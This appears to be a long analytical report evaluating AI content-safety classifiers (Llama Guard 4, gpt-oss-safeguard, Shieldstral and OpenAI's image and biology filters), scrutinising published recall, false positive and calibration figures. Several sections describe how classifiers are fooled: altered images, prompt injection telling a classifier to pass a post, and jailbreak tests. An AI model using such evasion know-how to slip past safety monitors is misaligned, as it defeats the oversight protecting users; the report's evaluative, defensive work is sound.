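### What one average hides

An average recall of 69% over thirteen categories could mean about 69% in each, or 74% in twelve and 9% in the last. The card's table would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a company that cared mainly about the last category would have almost no protection.

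The Vision card's F1 for responses varies widely by category, from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons. Specialized advice (0.764) and sex crimes (0.797) are also near the bottom. Someone building a service for teenagers and someone building a chemistry tutor would draw opposite conclusions from these scores, and they couldn't have done so from the overall F1 of 0.938.

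F1 is not the best measure for this purpose, however, because it depends on the share of test items that are harmful, which may differ between categories. If the classifier had its overall recall (91.6%) and false positive rate (1.6%) on child exploitation, but only about 2% of the items in that test were harmful, F1 would still be 0.698. The low score may therefore reflect a real weakness or only a shortage of harmful examples. Reporting the recall, false positive rate and number of items for each category would have settled the question.

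Some of the high scores look odd too. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts that the classifier lacks, and recommends more complex systems where those harms matter a lot. But defamation scored 0.967 and elections 0.957, among the best results in the Vision card. Perhaps the test items contained falsehoods that were easy to spot. An adopter who saw only the scores would have put the most trust in the classifier in categories where Meta advises caution.

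The Llama Guard 4 card repeats the warning but has no results by category. It omits other details that Meta used to publish:

- The 8B card gave F1 and the false positive rate for each of the seven non-English languages, with F1 from 0.834 for Thai to 0.943 for French. The newer card gives one average for all seven.
- The 8B card reported an F1 of 0.885 and a false positive rate of 12.5% for code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 4 has the category, but Meta's averages stop at the thirteenth, so there is no figure for it.
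- The Vision card gave results for prompts as well as responses, and they were quite different. Recall was 62% on prompts and 92% on responses.

Meta explained the last gap with the example of a user who sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the prompt is harmful depends on which object the user means, and the response usually makes that clear. An adopter could therefore check responses as well as prompts.

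### Limits and attacks

The Llama Guard 4 card has a short section on limitations. Besides the three categories that need current facts, Meta mentions that the original Llama model's training data may limit the classifier's common sense, language skills and grasp of the policy. Meta adds that most tests with images used only a few, typically three, so performance may differ with many more.

Some limits that could rule out Llama Guard 4 appear only in Meta's separate documentation. The model is not designed to classify an image without text, and text that accompanies an image should be in English. It also does not support images made by generative AI, so it would not suit a company that wants to check the output of an image generator. A team that read only the card could easily miss these limits, because the card presents the classifier as multilingual and built for images.

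The card warns that Llama Guard 4 "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks or prompt injection attacks" (prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model reads), but it gives no attack success rate. Meta had measured one for the previous generation. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) used full access to the model to alter the images in 100 harmful conversations and mislead the classifier. Slight alterations raised the share of harmful prompts that it passed as safe from 21% to 70%, but raised the share of harmful responses only from 6% to 22%. Attacks through the text of the prompt followed the same pattern on another 100 conversations.

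With so few items, each percentage could be off by up to ten points, but the jump from 21% to 70% is far too big to be chance. It is realistic to assume attackers have full access, because anyone can download the model and practise on their own copy. Chi and colleagues recommended checking both prompts and responses. An adopter could have used these results to decide where to put the classifier. The phrase "may be susceptible" doesn't help with any decision, because it is true of every safety classifier.

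The Llama Guard 4 card refers readers worried about attacks to another classifier, which Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes as a pair of small models that label a prompt as benign or malicious. Each model reads up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so adopters have to split longer prompts. The models take only text as input, so they would miss altered images like those Chi and colleagues tested. They also make errors, and the card gives no results for using them together with Llama Guard 4.

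### No sign of a successor

Meta does not appear to have replaced Llama Guard 4 or rewritten its card. In August 2026 the menu on Meta's developer site still listed Llama Guard 4 and nothing newer of its kind, although Meta had moved on from the Llama models to a family called Muse. meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for an open model that Meta released that month, strongly recommends running the model with "additional guardrails" without naming any. Developers who choose Llama Guard 4 will find no results with Muse models in its card, which predates Muse Glimmer by more than a year.

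## gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, classifiers that apply the user's own policy

Llama Guard 4 comes with a fixed list of harms, and an adopter whose rules differ from Meta's must accept the mismatch or rewrite the categories without test results. Two newer classifiers apply a policy that the adopter writes in plain language and supplies along with the content, instead of a fixed list. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, and the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. Anyone can download either one.

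### How a policy becomes a verdict

To build a conventional classifier, a developer collects thousands of examples, labels them under a policy and trains a model on them. As OpenAI points out, the model is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the model.

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the content together, reasons in writing about how one applies to the other, and then gives a conclusion. A gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could write one about fake reviews. The classifier handles text only and comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b (roughly the number of parameters in billions). OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

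Adopters can read the reasoning, which helps when a policy produces odd results, but it is not a dependable record of why the classifier flagged something. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), its technical report on the two models, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content and language that does not reflect the policy supplied.

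Shieldstral is much smaller, at 3 billion parameters, and accepts images as well as text. It does no written reasoning. As Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model card, explains, each request has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, one yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content to judge. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

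score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The default threshold is 0.5. An adopter with ten policies can either ask ten questions about each item, or list all ten harms in the instruction and ask once whether the content is unsafe.

### Why a test result covers only the policies tested

The error rate of these classifiers depends on both the model and the policy. A post explaining how to see through walls in a shooting game is acceptable under a policy on violence but violates a policy on cheating. A gaming forum that writes its own cheating policy has in effect built a new classifier that nobody has tested. A recall of 90% under the violence policy is very little evidence of recall under the forum's policy.

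Results vary a lot between sets of policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes another guard model that reads user-defined policies. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on one test of such policies and 71.8% on another.

A classifier can also score well without following the policy closely. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule in a longer policy and deleted only that rule, so that the correct label became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, changed its label to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard was presumably flagging much of the content because it looked harmful in general. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%.

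The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, but it suggests that their adopters should test whether the classifier's answer changes when the content stays the same and the policy changes. Adopters are most at risk if their policies allow something that most policies forbid, as when a fiction-writing service permits graphic violence. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same test to images, changing the policy so that the correct answer flips, and tests separately on policies not used in training.

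### What OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's main internal measure is multi-policy accuracy. Testers gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and about 32% for the general-purpose models they were made from.

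Those scores look low because the measure is strict, but OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, so readers cannot convert them into accuracy on one policy. If errors under different policies were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 68% accuracy on each policy if there were two policies per item, 86% if there were five and 93% if there were ten. Depending on that number, an adopter with a single policy could expect a wrong label on as many as one item in three or as few as one in fourteen. The adopter also cannot tell how many of the errors would be misses and how many would be false flags.

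The report also gives F1 on two public test sets.

| Test set | gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20b | Safety Reasoner (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| ToxicChat | 79.3% | 79.9% | 81.3% |

For the 2022 set, the testers used OpenAI's internal safety policies, with one adapted to later changes. For ToxicChat, they wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies. The report includes neither the policies nor the prompt, so an adopter can't check how close its own policy is to those used in the tests.

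The report doesn't include recall or false positive rates, but an adopter can work out limits on both for ToxicChat because about 7% of its prompts are toxic. At that prevalence, an F1 of 79.9% requires a recall of at least 66% and a false positive rate of at most about 4%. These limits are useful to someone with a chatbot and a general policy on toxicity, but not to the gaming forum.

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, so a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. It also takes a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. To deal with this, OpenAI screens content with small classifiers first, or runs Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes later. Screening first lowers overall recall if the small classifier misses harmful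 items, because the larger model never sees them. If the small classifier forwards 95% of harmful items and gpt-oss-safeguard flags 90% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. If the model runs in the background, some users will see harmful content before anyone intervenes.

### Tests of something other than classification

Most of the technical report is about how the models behave as chatbots. OpenAI advises against that use, but tested it because anyone can download the models and use them that way. The report has sections on languages, jailbreaks and bias, which an adopter would look for, but the results in them do not measure classification.

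To test performance across languages, OpenAI used MMMLU, a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9%, from 60.2% in Yoruba to 85.3% in Spanish. OpenAI notes that this does not directly assess classification under a policy. A model might answer exam questions well in Swahili and still miss Swahili slang for a drug.

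In the jailbreak test, the models avoided unsafe answers to between 92% and 99% of the prompts, depending on the model and the category. This measures how often a trick gets the model to produce harmful text, not how often an attacker can get a harmful post labelled as acceptable. The bias test measures stereotyping in answers to questions, so it doesn't provide classification errors by subgroup.

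OpenAI argues that resistance to jailbreaks is less important for these models because the recommended uses are internal. But a classifier's input often comes from the people it is meant to stop, and a post can contain an instruction to label it safe. The closest test in the report checks whether a user message can make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the models they came from.

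Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) later tested the smaller model on harder material in *CorrectGuard*, using 13 public test sets that included jailbreaks, hidden instructions and attempts to extract information. Its accuracy averaged 69%. It wrongly flagged 6% of harmless items and missed 49% of harmful ones. An adopter relying on the model's ToxicChat results would have greatly overestimated its performance on these attacks.

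OpenAI also published six policies for others to use, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI warned that developers who struggle to write precise rules can end up with gaps in protection or overly broad filtering, which is a good reason to offer ready-made policies. But the announcement gives no error rates for them, even though OpenAI had both the policies and the classifier and could have tested the exact combination that adopters would run.

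### What Mistral reported for Shieldstral

Mistral's card consists largely of F1 tables. The selection below also includes Mistral's results for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Test set | Content | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| OpenAI's 2022 set | Prompts | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| HarmBench | Prompts | 99.4% | 94.5% |
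| WildGuardTest | Responses | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Aegis v2 | Responses | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| RTP-LX | Prompts, 28 languages | 70.3% | 83.9% |
| VLGuard | Images | 97.7% | – |
| UnsafeBench | Images | 81.8% | – |
| LlavaGuard | Images | 72.0% | – |

Mistral's scores for gpt-oss-safeguard on the first two sets are within about a point of OpenAI's own, so those figures seem solid. The 99.4% on HarmBench is less impressive than it looks, because all the prompts in that set are harmful requests and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

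Mistral states a threshold of 0.5 for Shieldstral, but the card does not report recall, false positive rate, prevalence or attack success rate. It also omits the question and strictness setting used for each score. The card lists three limits: reliability varies between languages and domains, some training labels are wrong, and disguised text or very long documents can reduce reliability.

The technical report is much more informative about languages. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) breaks down F1 on prompts by language. Shieldstral scored 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. The card lists twelve languages, including Arabic but not Indonesian. In the same table, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 87.7%, 83.9% and 78.5% in those three languages. Mistral published the evidence on multilingual classification that OpenAI's report lacks.

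The card presents adaptation to new policies as Shieldstral's main feature, but the test of this is in the technical report, not in the card's tables. Mistral's researchers drew up 52 detailed harm categories, separate from those used in training, and had language models write pairs of texts, with one text violating the category in question and the other violating a neighbouring one. For example, when asked whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, Shieldstral should answer "yes" if the text describes a beating and "no" if it describes a kidnapping. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% on this test, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

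This is a good test of whether a classifier can tell one harm from another. It is a weaker test of how the classifier handles ordinary traffic, because even the "acceptable" items are harmful. The researchers also had a second language model check every item and discarded those where it disagreed with the label, which probably removed many borderline cases. The policies were not entirely new to Shieldstral, because its training data has loose counterparts to 10 of the 12 broad groups of harms.

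The results on a similar set, which the researchers used during development, allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Before safety training, the underlying model flagged nothing and was right on 37.8% of the items. Those must be the acceptable items, so about 62% of the set must be violations. The finished Shieldstral had a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 85.7% on this set, which implies a false positive rate of about 12%. Flagging every item in the set would already give an F1 of about 77%.

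An earlier version, trained only on public data, had a recall of 46% on the development set. Recall rose sharply after the researchers added training texts generated in much the same way as the test items. If an adopter's policy resembles neither the public data nor the generated texts, recall might therefore be closer to 46% than to 86%.

### Mapping an adopter's harms onto the harms tested

A developer can't test every policy in advance, but an adopter can check which of the harms in its policy the developer tested. For each harm, the adopter should find the closest test category, compare the definitions, and note the result and anything the test leaves out. A dating app considering Shieldstral might produce this table from the category results in the technical report.

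| Harm on the app | Closest category tested | What the test leaves out | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | Violent threats | Little | 91.9% |
| Adults approaching children | Child grooming | Contact that builds up over weeks | 88.5% |
| Romance scams | Consumer fraud | Affection used to gain trust | 93.8% |
| Threats to publish intimate photos | Emotional blackmail | The sexual element | 92.8% |
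| Fake profiles | Identity deception | Whether the photos belong to the user | 77.9% |
| Posts that instruct the classifier to pass them | None | Everything | – |

The app's developers can now decide where to focus their own testing. Threats look reasonably well covered. Fake profiles have the lowest score of all 52 categories, and no classifier can tell from a profile's text alone whether the photos are stolen. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 96.0% on identity deception, so the developers might also use a different classifier for that harm. The last row has no result because Mistral left jailbreaks and hidden instructions out of this test and relied on other benchmarks for them.

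An adopter could not fill in such a table from OpenAI's report, which has no classification results by category.

Classifiers often perform much better on some categories than on others. *Poly-Guard*, also known as GuardSet-X, tests how well classifiers cover the rules that organisations publish. Its developers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policies in eight fields, including social media, finance and law. For each rule, language models wrote content that broke it and content on the same subject that did not. The developers tested 19 guard models on this content. Under Instagram's rules, average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

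Half the items in the set are violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. Even the hate speech average is only slightly higher. A single classifier with an F1 of 0.273 on such a test would catch fewer than a third of the violations. On social media as a whole, average precision was 70% and average recall 48%, so the models missed violations far more often than they wrongly flagged other items.

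Performance also differed between fields. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity but 5.3% on rules from the EU's AI Act. Average F1 under Instagram's rules roughly doubled from the first Llama Guard to the fourth (0.294 to 0.605), but the fourth did slightly worse than the third on hate speech (0.734 against 0.777). An adopter concerned mainly with hate speech could have upgraded because of the average and got worse results.

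The cause of a low score matters for classifiers that read policies, because an adopter can write a rule to cover an omitted harm but can't fix weak recognition that way. The 19 models tested did not include gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, so it is unclear how much a written rule on identity misrepresentation would help them. The test items are also synthetic, and most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

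### What a calibrated score would mean

In its launch announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral also promises "a calibrated yes/no probability" that adopters can use to set thresholds or rank items. If the scores do match how often items violate the policy, a review team can use them to estimate its workload.

Neither the card nor the technical report supports the claim with a measurement. The card calls the score "continuous", which only means that it can take any value between 0 and 1. Calvi and colleagues use the word "calibrated" only to describe how strictly the model learned to judge different kinds of data. Dividing P(yes) by the sum of P(yes) and P(no) produces a number that looks like a probability but may not be an accurate one.

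The usual measurement is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester takes the classifier's confidence in each verdict, so that a score of 0.9 is a flag with 90% confidence and a score of 0.1 is a pass with 90% confidence. The tester then sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

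Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts.

| Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 4.8% |
| 300 | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 3.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5% |

The ECE is 8.3%, and the classifier is overconfident in every bin.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still give badly calibrated scores to the messages it flags. Suppose it passes 98,000 of 100,000 messages with perfectly calibrated confidence and flags the other 2,000 with an average score of 0.9, although only 30% of those are harmful. The gap among flagged messages is 60 points, but they are 2% of the total, so the ECE is 1.2%. An adopter who reviews flagged messages needs the table of bins, or at least a separate ECE for those messages.

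### What studies of calibration have found

The first broad study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covered nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). The researchers consider anything above 10% poor.

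ECE varied widely around the averages. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. Llama Guard 2's ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%, depending on which chatbot had written the responses. The classifier's scores could therefore have become much less trustworthy when an adopter switched chatbots.

Calibration got worse under attack, especially on prompts. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Most of that calibration error must come from correct verdicts with confidence that was too low. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Someone who saw only the ECE might have corrected the scores in the wrong direction.

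Liu and colleagues asked developers to report calibration when they release a guard model. The models they studied are now old, but poor calibration has persisted. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports ECEs of 23% to 29% for two Llama Guard 3 models on one benchmark, even after extra training that had improved their calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate open guard models, and 8.8% for their own model. They also counted how often each classifier was wrong with more than 90% confidence. An adopter can act on that count more easily, because a reviewer who checks only uncertain cases will never see those errors.

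Adopters can often correct overconfidence themselves with temperature scaling. They convert each score to log-odds, divide by a constant fitted to labelled examples, and convert back. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 and the ranking of items stay the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that this method reduced the ECE of a guard model without written reasoning from 4.3% to 1.5%.

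The method works only if the scores have some spread. Na also tested a guard model that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, because such a model's reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model writes it. When Na set the threshold to allow a false positive rate of only 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. Running the model several times and counting the flags would not have helped much either, since repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Na did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but that model also reasons before it answers, and OpenAI's report has no calibration results. Adopters should look at the scores they can extract before planning to adjust a threshold.

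Shieldstral's scores can vary, but a threshold that works for one question may not work for another. *UniGuard* (2026) found that confidence scores from a guard model without calibration training were not stable across types of task, including classification under a supplied policy. It is safest to check calibration separately for each question and strictness setting, which takes a fair amount of labelling. If an adopter labels 100 items that scored around 0.8 and finds 80 violations, the true share could still be between about 71% and 87%.

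## OpenAI's system cards and the filters around its models

Adopters can download Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral and test it on their own data. OpenAI's filters around its own models come only as part of the product, but other companies rely on them too. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, for example, OpenAI screened requests from outside developers' apps for dangerous biology. It could flag an app's users and then hold back answers to them or ban them. Developers learn about the errors of such filters mainly from OpenAI's system cards.

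### Two filters around an image generator

The April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives unusually detailed figures for filters that work together. Classifiers first check the user's request and refuse it if it breaks OpenAI's policy. A reasoning model then checks the text and images going into the generator, and the finished image before the user sees it.

To test these filters, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images that violate its policies on subjects such as violence and sexual content. A separate model, the grader, picked out the images that did violate policy. OpenAI then counted how many of those each filter would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the image model reasons and uses tools before producing an image.

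| Measure | What it counts | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | All images from the test prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | Images that the grader judged to break policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image filter | Violating images that this filter caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt filter | Violating images whose prompts this filter caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
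| Prompt filter only | Violating images that the prompt filter caught and the image filter missed | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Combined recall | Violating images that at least one filter caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Undetected | Violating images that both filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output | Generated images that were acceptable or caught | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

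The thinking column has more images because OpenAI ran the same prompts several times. The first run had produced too few violating images to measure recall well.

### Why an adopter needs the combined figure

Suppose an image filter catches 80% of violating images and a prompt filter catches 60%. If their errors are independent, the prompt filter also catches 60% of the images that the image filter misses, so the combined recall is:

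1 − (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.60) = 92%

Suppose the tester measures 88% instead. Of every 100 violating images, the image filter misses 20, and the prompt filter catches only 8 of those 20 instead of the expected 12. The two filters tend to miss the same items, perhaps because a coded phrase hides the intent of the prompt and an obscure symbol hides the meaning of the picture. An adopter who assumed the filters were independent would expect 8 misses per 100 but get 12.

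The two separate figures don't narrow down the combined recall much. With recalls of 80% for the image filter and 60% for the prompt filter, the combined recall could be anywhere from 80%, if the prompt filter catches nothing new, to 100%, if it catches everything the image filter misses. Finding the actual figure requires testing both filters on the same items.

In OpenAI's test, the errors of the prompt filter and the image filter overlapped little. If the errors had been independent, combined recall would have been 97.1% in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode. The measured figures were 96.1% and 87.5%, and differences this small could be due to chance. The prompt filter is therefore a useful backup for the image filter, at least on these prompts.

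The "prompt filter only" row also shows how much each filter adds. In standard mode, 27 violating images got past both filters. Without the prompt filter, 87 would have got through, and without the image filter, 156 would have. The prompt filter caught 77.2% of violating images on its own, but adding it to the image filter raised the share caught by only 8.8 percentage points. A developer deciding whether a second filter justifies its cost and delay needs to know that increase, and the second filter's own recall is a poor substitute.

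### Recall depends on the generator

Both filters did much worse in thinking mode, where the prompt filter's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless images. The model probably succeeds most often with plainly harmful requests, which are also the easiest for a filter to catch, so the remaining violations would be subtler. If so, the filters may be no weaker in thinking mode but have harder images to judge.

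The "safe output" figures hide this difference because they combine the behaviour of the generator with that of the filters:

safe output = 1 − (share of images that violate policy) × (1 − combined recall)

In thinking mode, the model produces fewer violating images but the filters miss a larger share of them, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Someone who put the same filters around a generator that produces more violating images could not expect 99%. If half of that generator's images on such prompts violated policy and the filters kept their recall of 96.1%, about 2% of all images would violate policy and reach the user. With a recall of 87.5%, about 6% would.

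OpenAI stresses that its prompts do not represent ordinary use, so the 99.1% figure doesn't estimate the share of ChatGPT images that are safe. The table also has no false positive rate. In standard mode, the grader found 2,427 of the images acceptable, and OpenAI counts all of them as safe outputs, whether or not a filter would have blocked them. A filter that blocked every image would score 100% on both combined recall and safe output. A company making educational pictures about war or anatomy can't tell from this card how many of its customers' legitimate requests the filters will block.

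### What recall against a model's labels can show

All these figures depend on the grader, which OpenAI ran with high reasoning effort, using the consensus of ten judgements for each image. The recall of 96.1% is therefore the share of images flagged by the grader that the faster filters would also have caught. This figure is informative when the grader is better than the filters, and measuring it is a cheap way to compare two versions of a filter on thousands of images.

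Taking the majority of ten judgements reduces random error. If a grader gets a certain image wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the grader doesn't recognise an extremist symbol, it will probably misjudge the image all ten times.

The grader's blind spots inflate measured recall if the filters share them. Suppose a test produces 1,000 images that violate the policy. The grader flags 900 of them, and the filters catch 865 of those, so measured recall is 96.1%. The filters catch only 30 of the 100 images that the grader missed, so true recall is 89.5%. The other 70 don't count as misses in the results because the grader labelled them acceptable. This could realistically happen when one company writes the policy and builds both the filters and the grader.

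The filters look worse than they are when the grader marks acceptable images as violations. If it did so for 20 of the 27 undetected images, the filters were right to pass those 20, and only 7 real violations got through.

The rule for reaching a consensus also matters, and OpenAI doesn't state it. An image that the grader marks as a violation 90% of the time will almost certainly get a majority of ten votes, but it has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten. Requiring unanimity would therefore remove many borderline images from the count of violations. Filters probably miss those images most often, so measured recall would rise.

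Human reviewers could check much of this quickly, since one person could look at all 27 undetected images in an afternoon. Finding violations that the grader missed would take more work, because they would be among the 2,427 images it passed. Even if a random sample of 300 of those contained none, there could still be about 24 in the whole set, nearly as many as the 27 undetected images. The card does not report how often the grader and human reviewers agree.

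### What changed in the next image card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on September 8, 2026, divides the test prompts into those that led to a safe image, those that OpenAI's filters blocked, and those that led to a violating image the user would have seen. It gives these shares for nine policy categories, which the earlier card did not do, but it no longer reports recall for each filter or for both combined.

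A reader can estimate combined recall by dividing the blocked share by the sum of the blocked and shown shares. The estimate assumes that every blocked prompt would have produced a violating image, so true recall is lower if some would have produced harmless ones. The table covers GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Violation shown | Estimated recall |
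|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

The filters seem to catch nearly all sexual images but miss about a fifth of those that help with wrongdoing. The April card's combined figure would not have shown this difference. The percentages imply about 245 prompts in the wrongdoing category, of which 25 were blocked and 7 led to a violation, so the true recall could be from about 61% to 89%. For extremism, OpenAI reports that no violating images got through, but the percentages imply only 39 prompts, so a rate of 7% would be compatible with that result.

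OpenAI also added significance tests, which found that neither new model differed significantly from Images 2.0 in the share of violations shown. It now warns that its automated labels may contain errors. These are improvements, but the April card was more useful to a developer deciding whether to add its own prompt filter.

### The biology monitors

OpenAI also runs filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It first described them in detail in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), which covers a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. A fast classifier decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, called the monitor, decides whether the content would help someone make a weapon or carry out other high-risk work.

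The two image filters work in parallel, and either can block an image, so the second one raises recall. The biology filters work in series, so overall recall can't be higher than the topic classifier's.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

OpenAI chose a threshold that gave the topic classifier a recall of at least 95% when tested on a sample representing its real traffic. An adopter with similar traffic could therefore use the precision figure directly, which is rare for published figures. However, the labels were "synthetic", which suggests that a model supplied them.

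OpenAI tested the monitor on jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and on borderline questions about research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Biology experts labelled these by hand. The test is therefore difficult and well labelled, but it shows little about how the monitor handles ordinary questions. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision in return for high recall and that the filters will sometimes block safe uses. It doesn't state what share of the test items were harmful, so the rate of false alarms can only be estimated. If half were harmful, the figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable items. If 30% were harmful, the rate falls to about 20%.

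Multiplying the two recalls gives a rough estimate of 80% for the whole system. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different test sets. OpenAI did not report a combined recall.

The GPT-5 card repeated all these figures a month later. OpenAI had not retested the filters because they were the same ones. Reusing the figures is reasonable for the topic classifier's performance on users' questions, but less so for the monitor's performance on answers, which a different model was now writing. The Images 2.0 results show how much recall can change when the generator changes.

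By the time of the card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from 2026, precision and F1 had gone. OpenAI reports only recall, now for the topic classifier and monitor working together:

| | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

OpenAI does not define "overall", but a conversation probably counts as caught if the filters flag either the prompt or the answer. The figure can't be an average of the other two columns, because it is higher than both. If this reading is right and all three columns cover the same conversations, the filters often miss both the prompt and the answer in the same conversation. If the misses were independent, about 1.3% of the biology cases would have gone undetected, but the actual figure is 5.2%. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers adds less than one percentage point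 to the share caught.

The 83.8% figure is for the monitor alone on hard cases, while the 94.8% figure is for the whole system on a different test set, which mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. The increase is therefore not evidence of progress. Without precision or a false positive rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the monitor now simply flags more. The GPT-5.6 card gives a figure for unnecessary refusals of harmless biology questions, but it covers only the model's own refusals, not blocks by the monitor.

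The image cards contain even less about biology. For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested its monitor on 772 images and reported only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text filters, without saying which text figures it meant. The Images 2.5 card repeats the comparison but omits the number of images.

### An outside test of the whole system

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two-stage design and the same kind of test set. It also includes results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio sent harmful and benign requests to the model with its safeguards on, and counted both blocked requests and answers that avoided the substance of the question.

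| | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

SecureBio's 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the 94.8% that OpenAI reported for the monitoring system alone, even though SecureBio also counted the model's own refusals. SecureBio decided which requests the model should refuse, and its choices may not match OpenAI's policy. It also noted that the answers it counted as failures varied in risk. Still, by SecureBio's standard, a developer who took 94.8% as the chance of stopping a dangerous request would have been far too confident.

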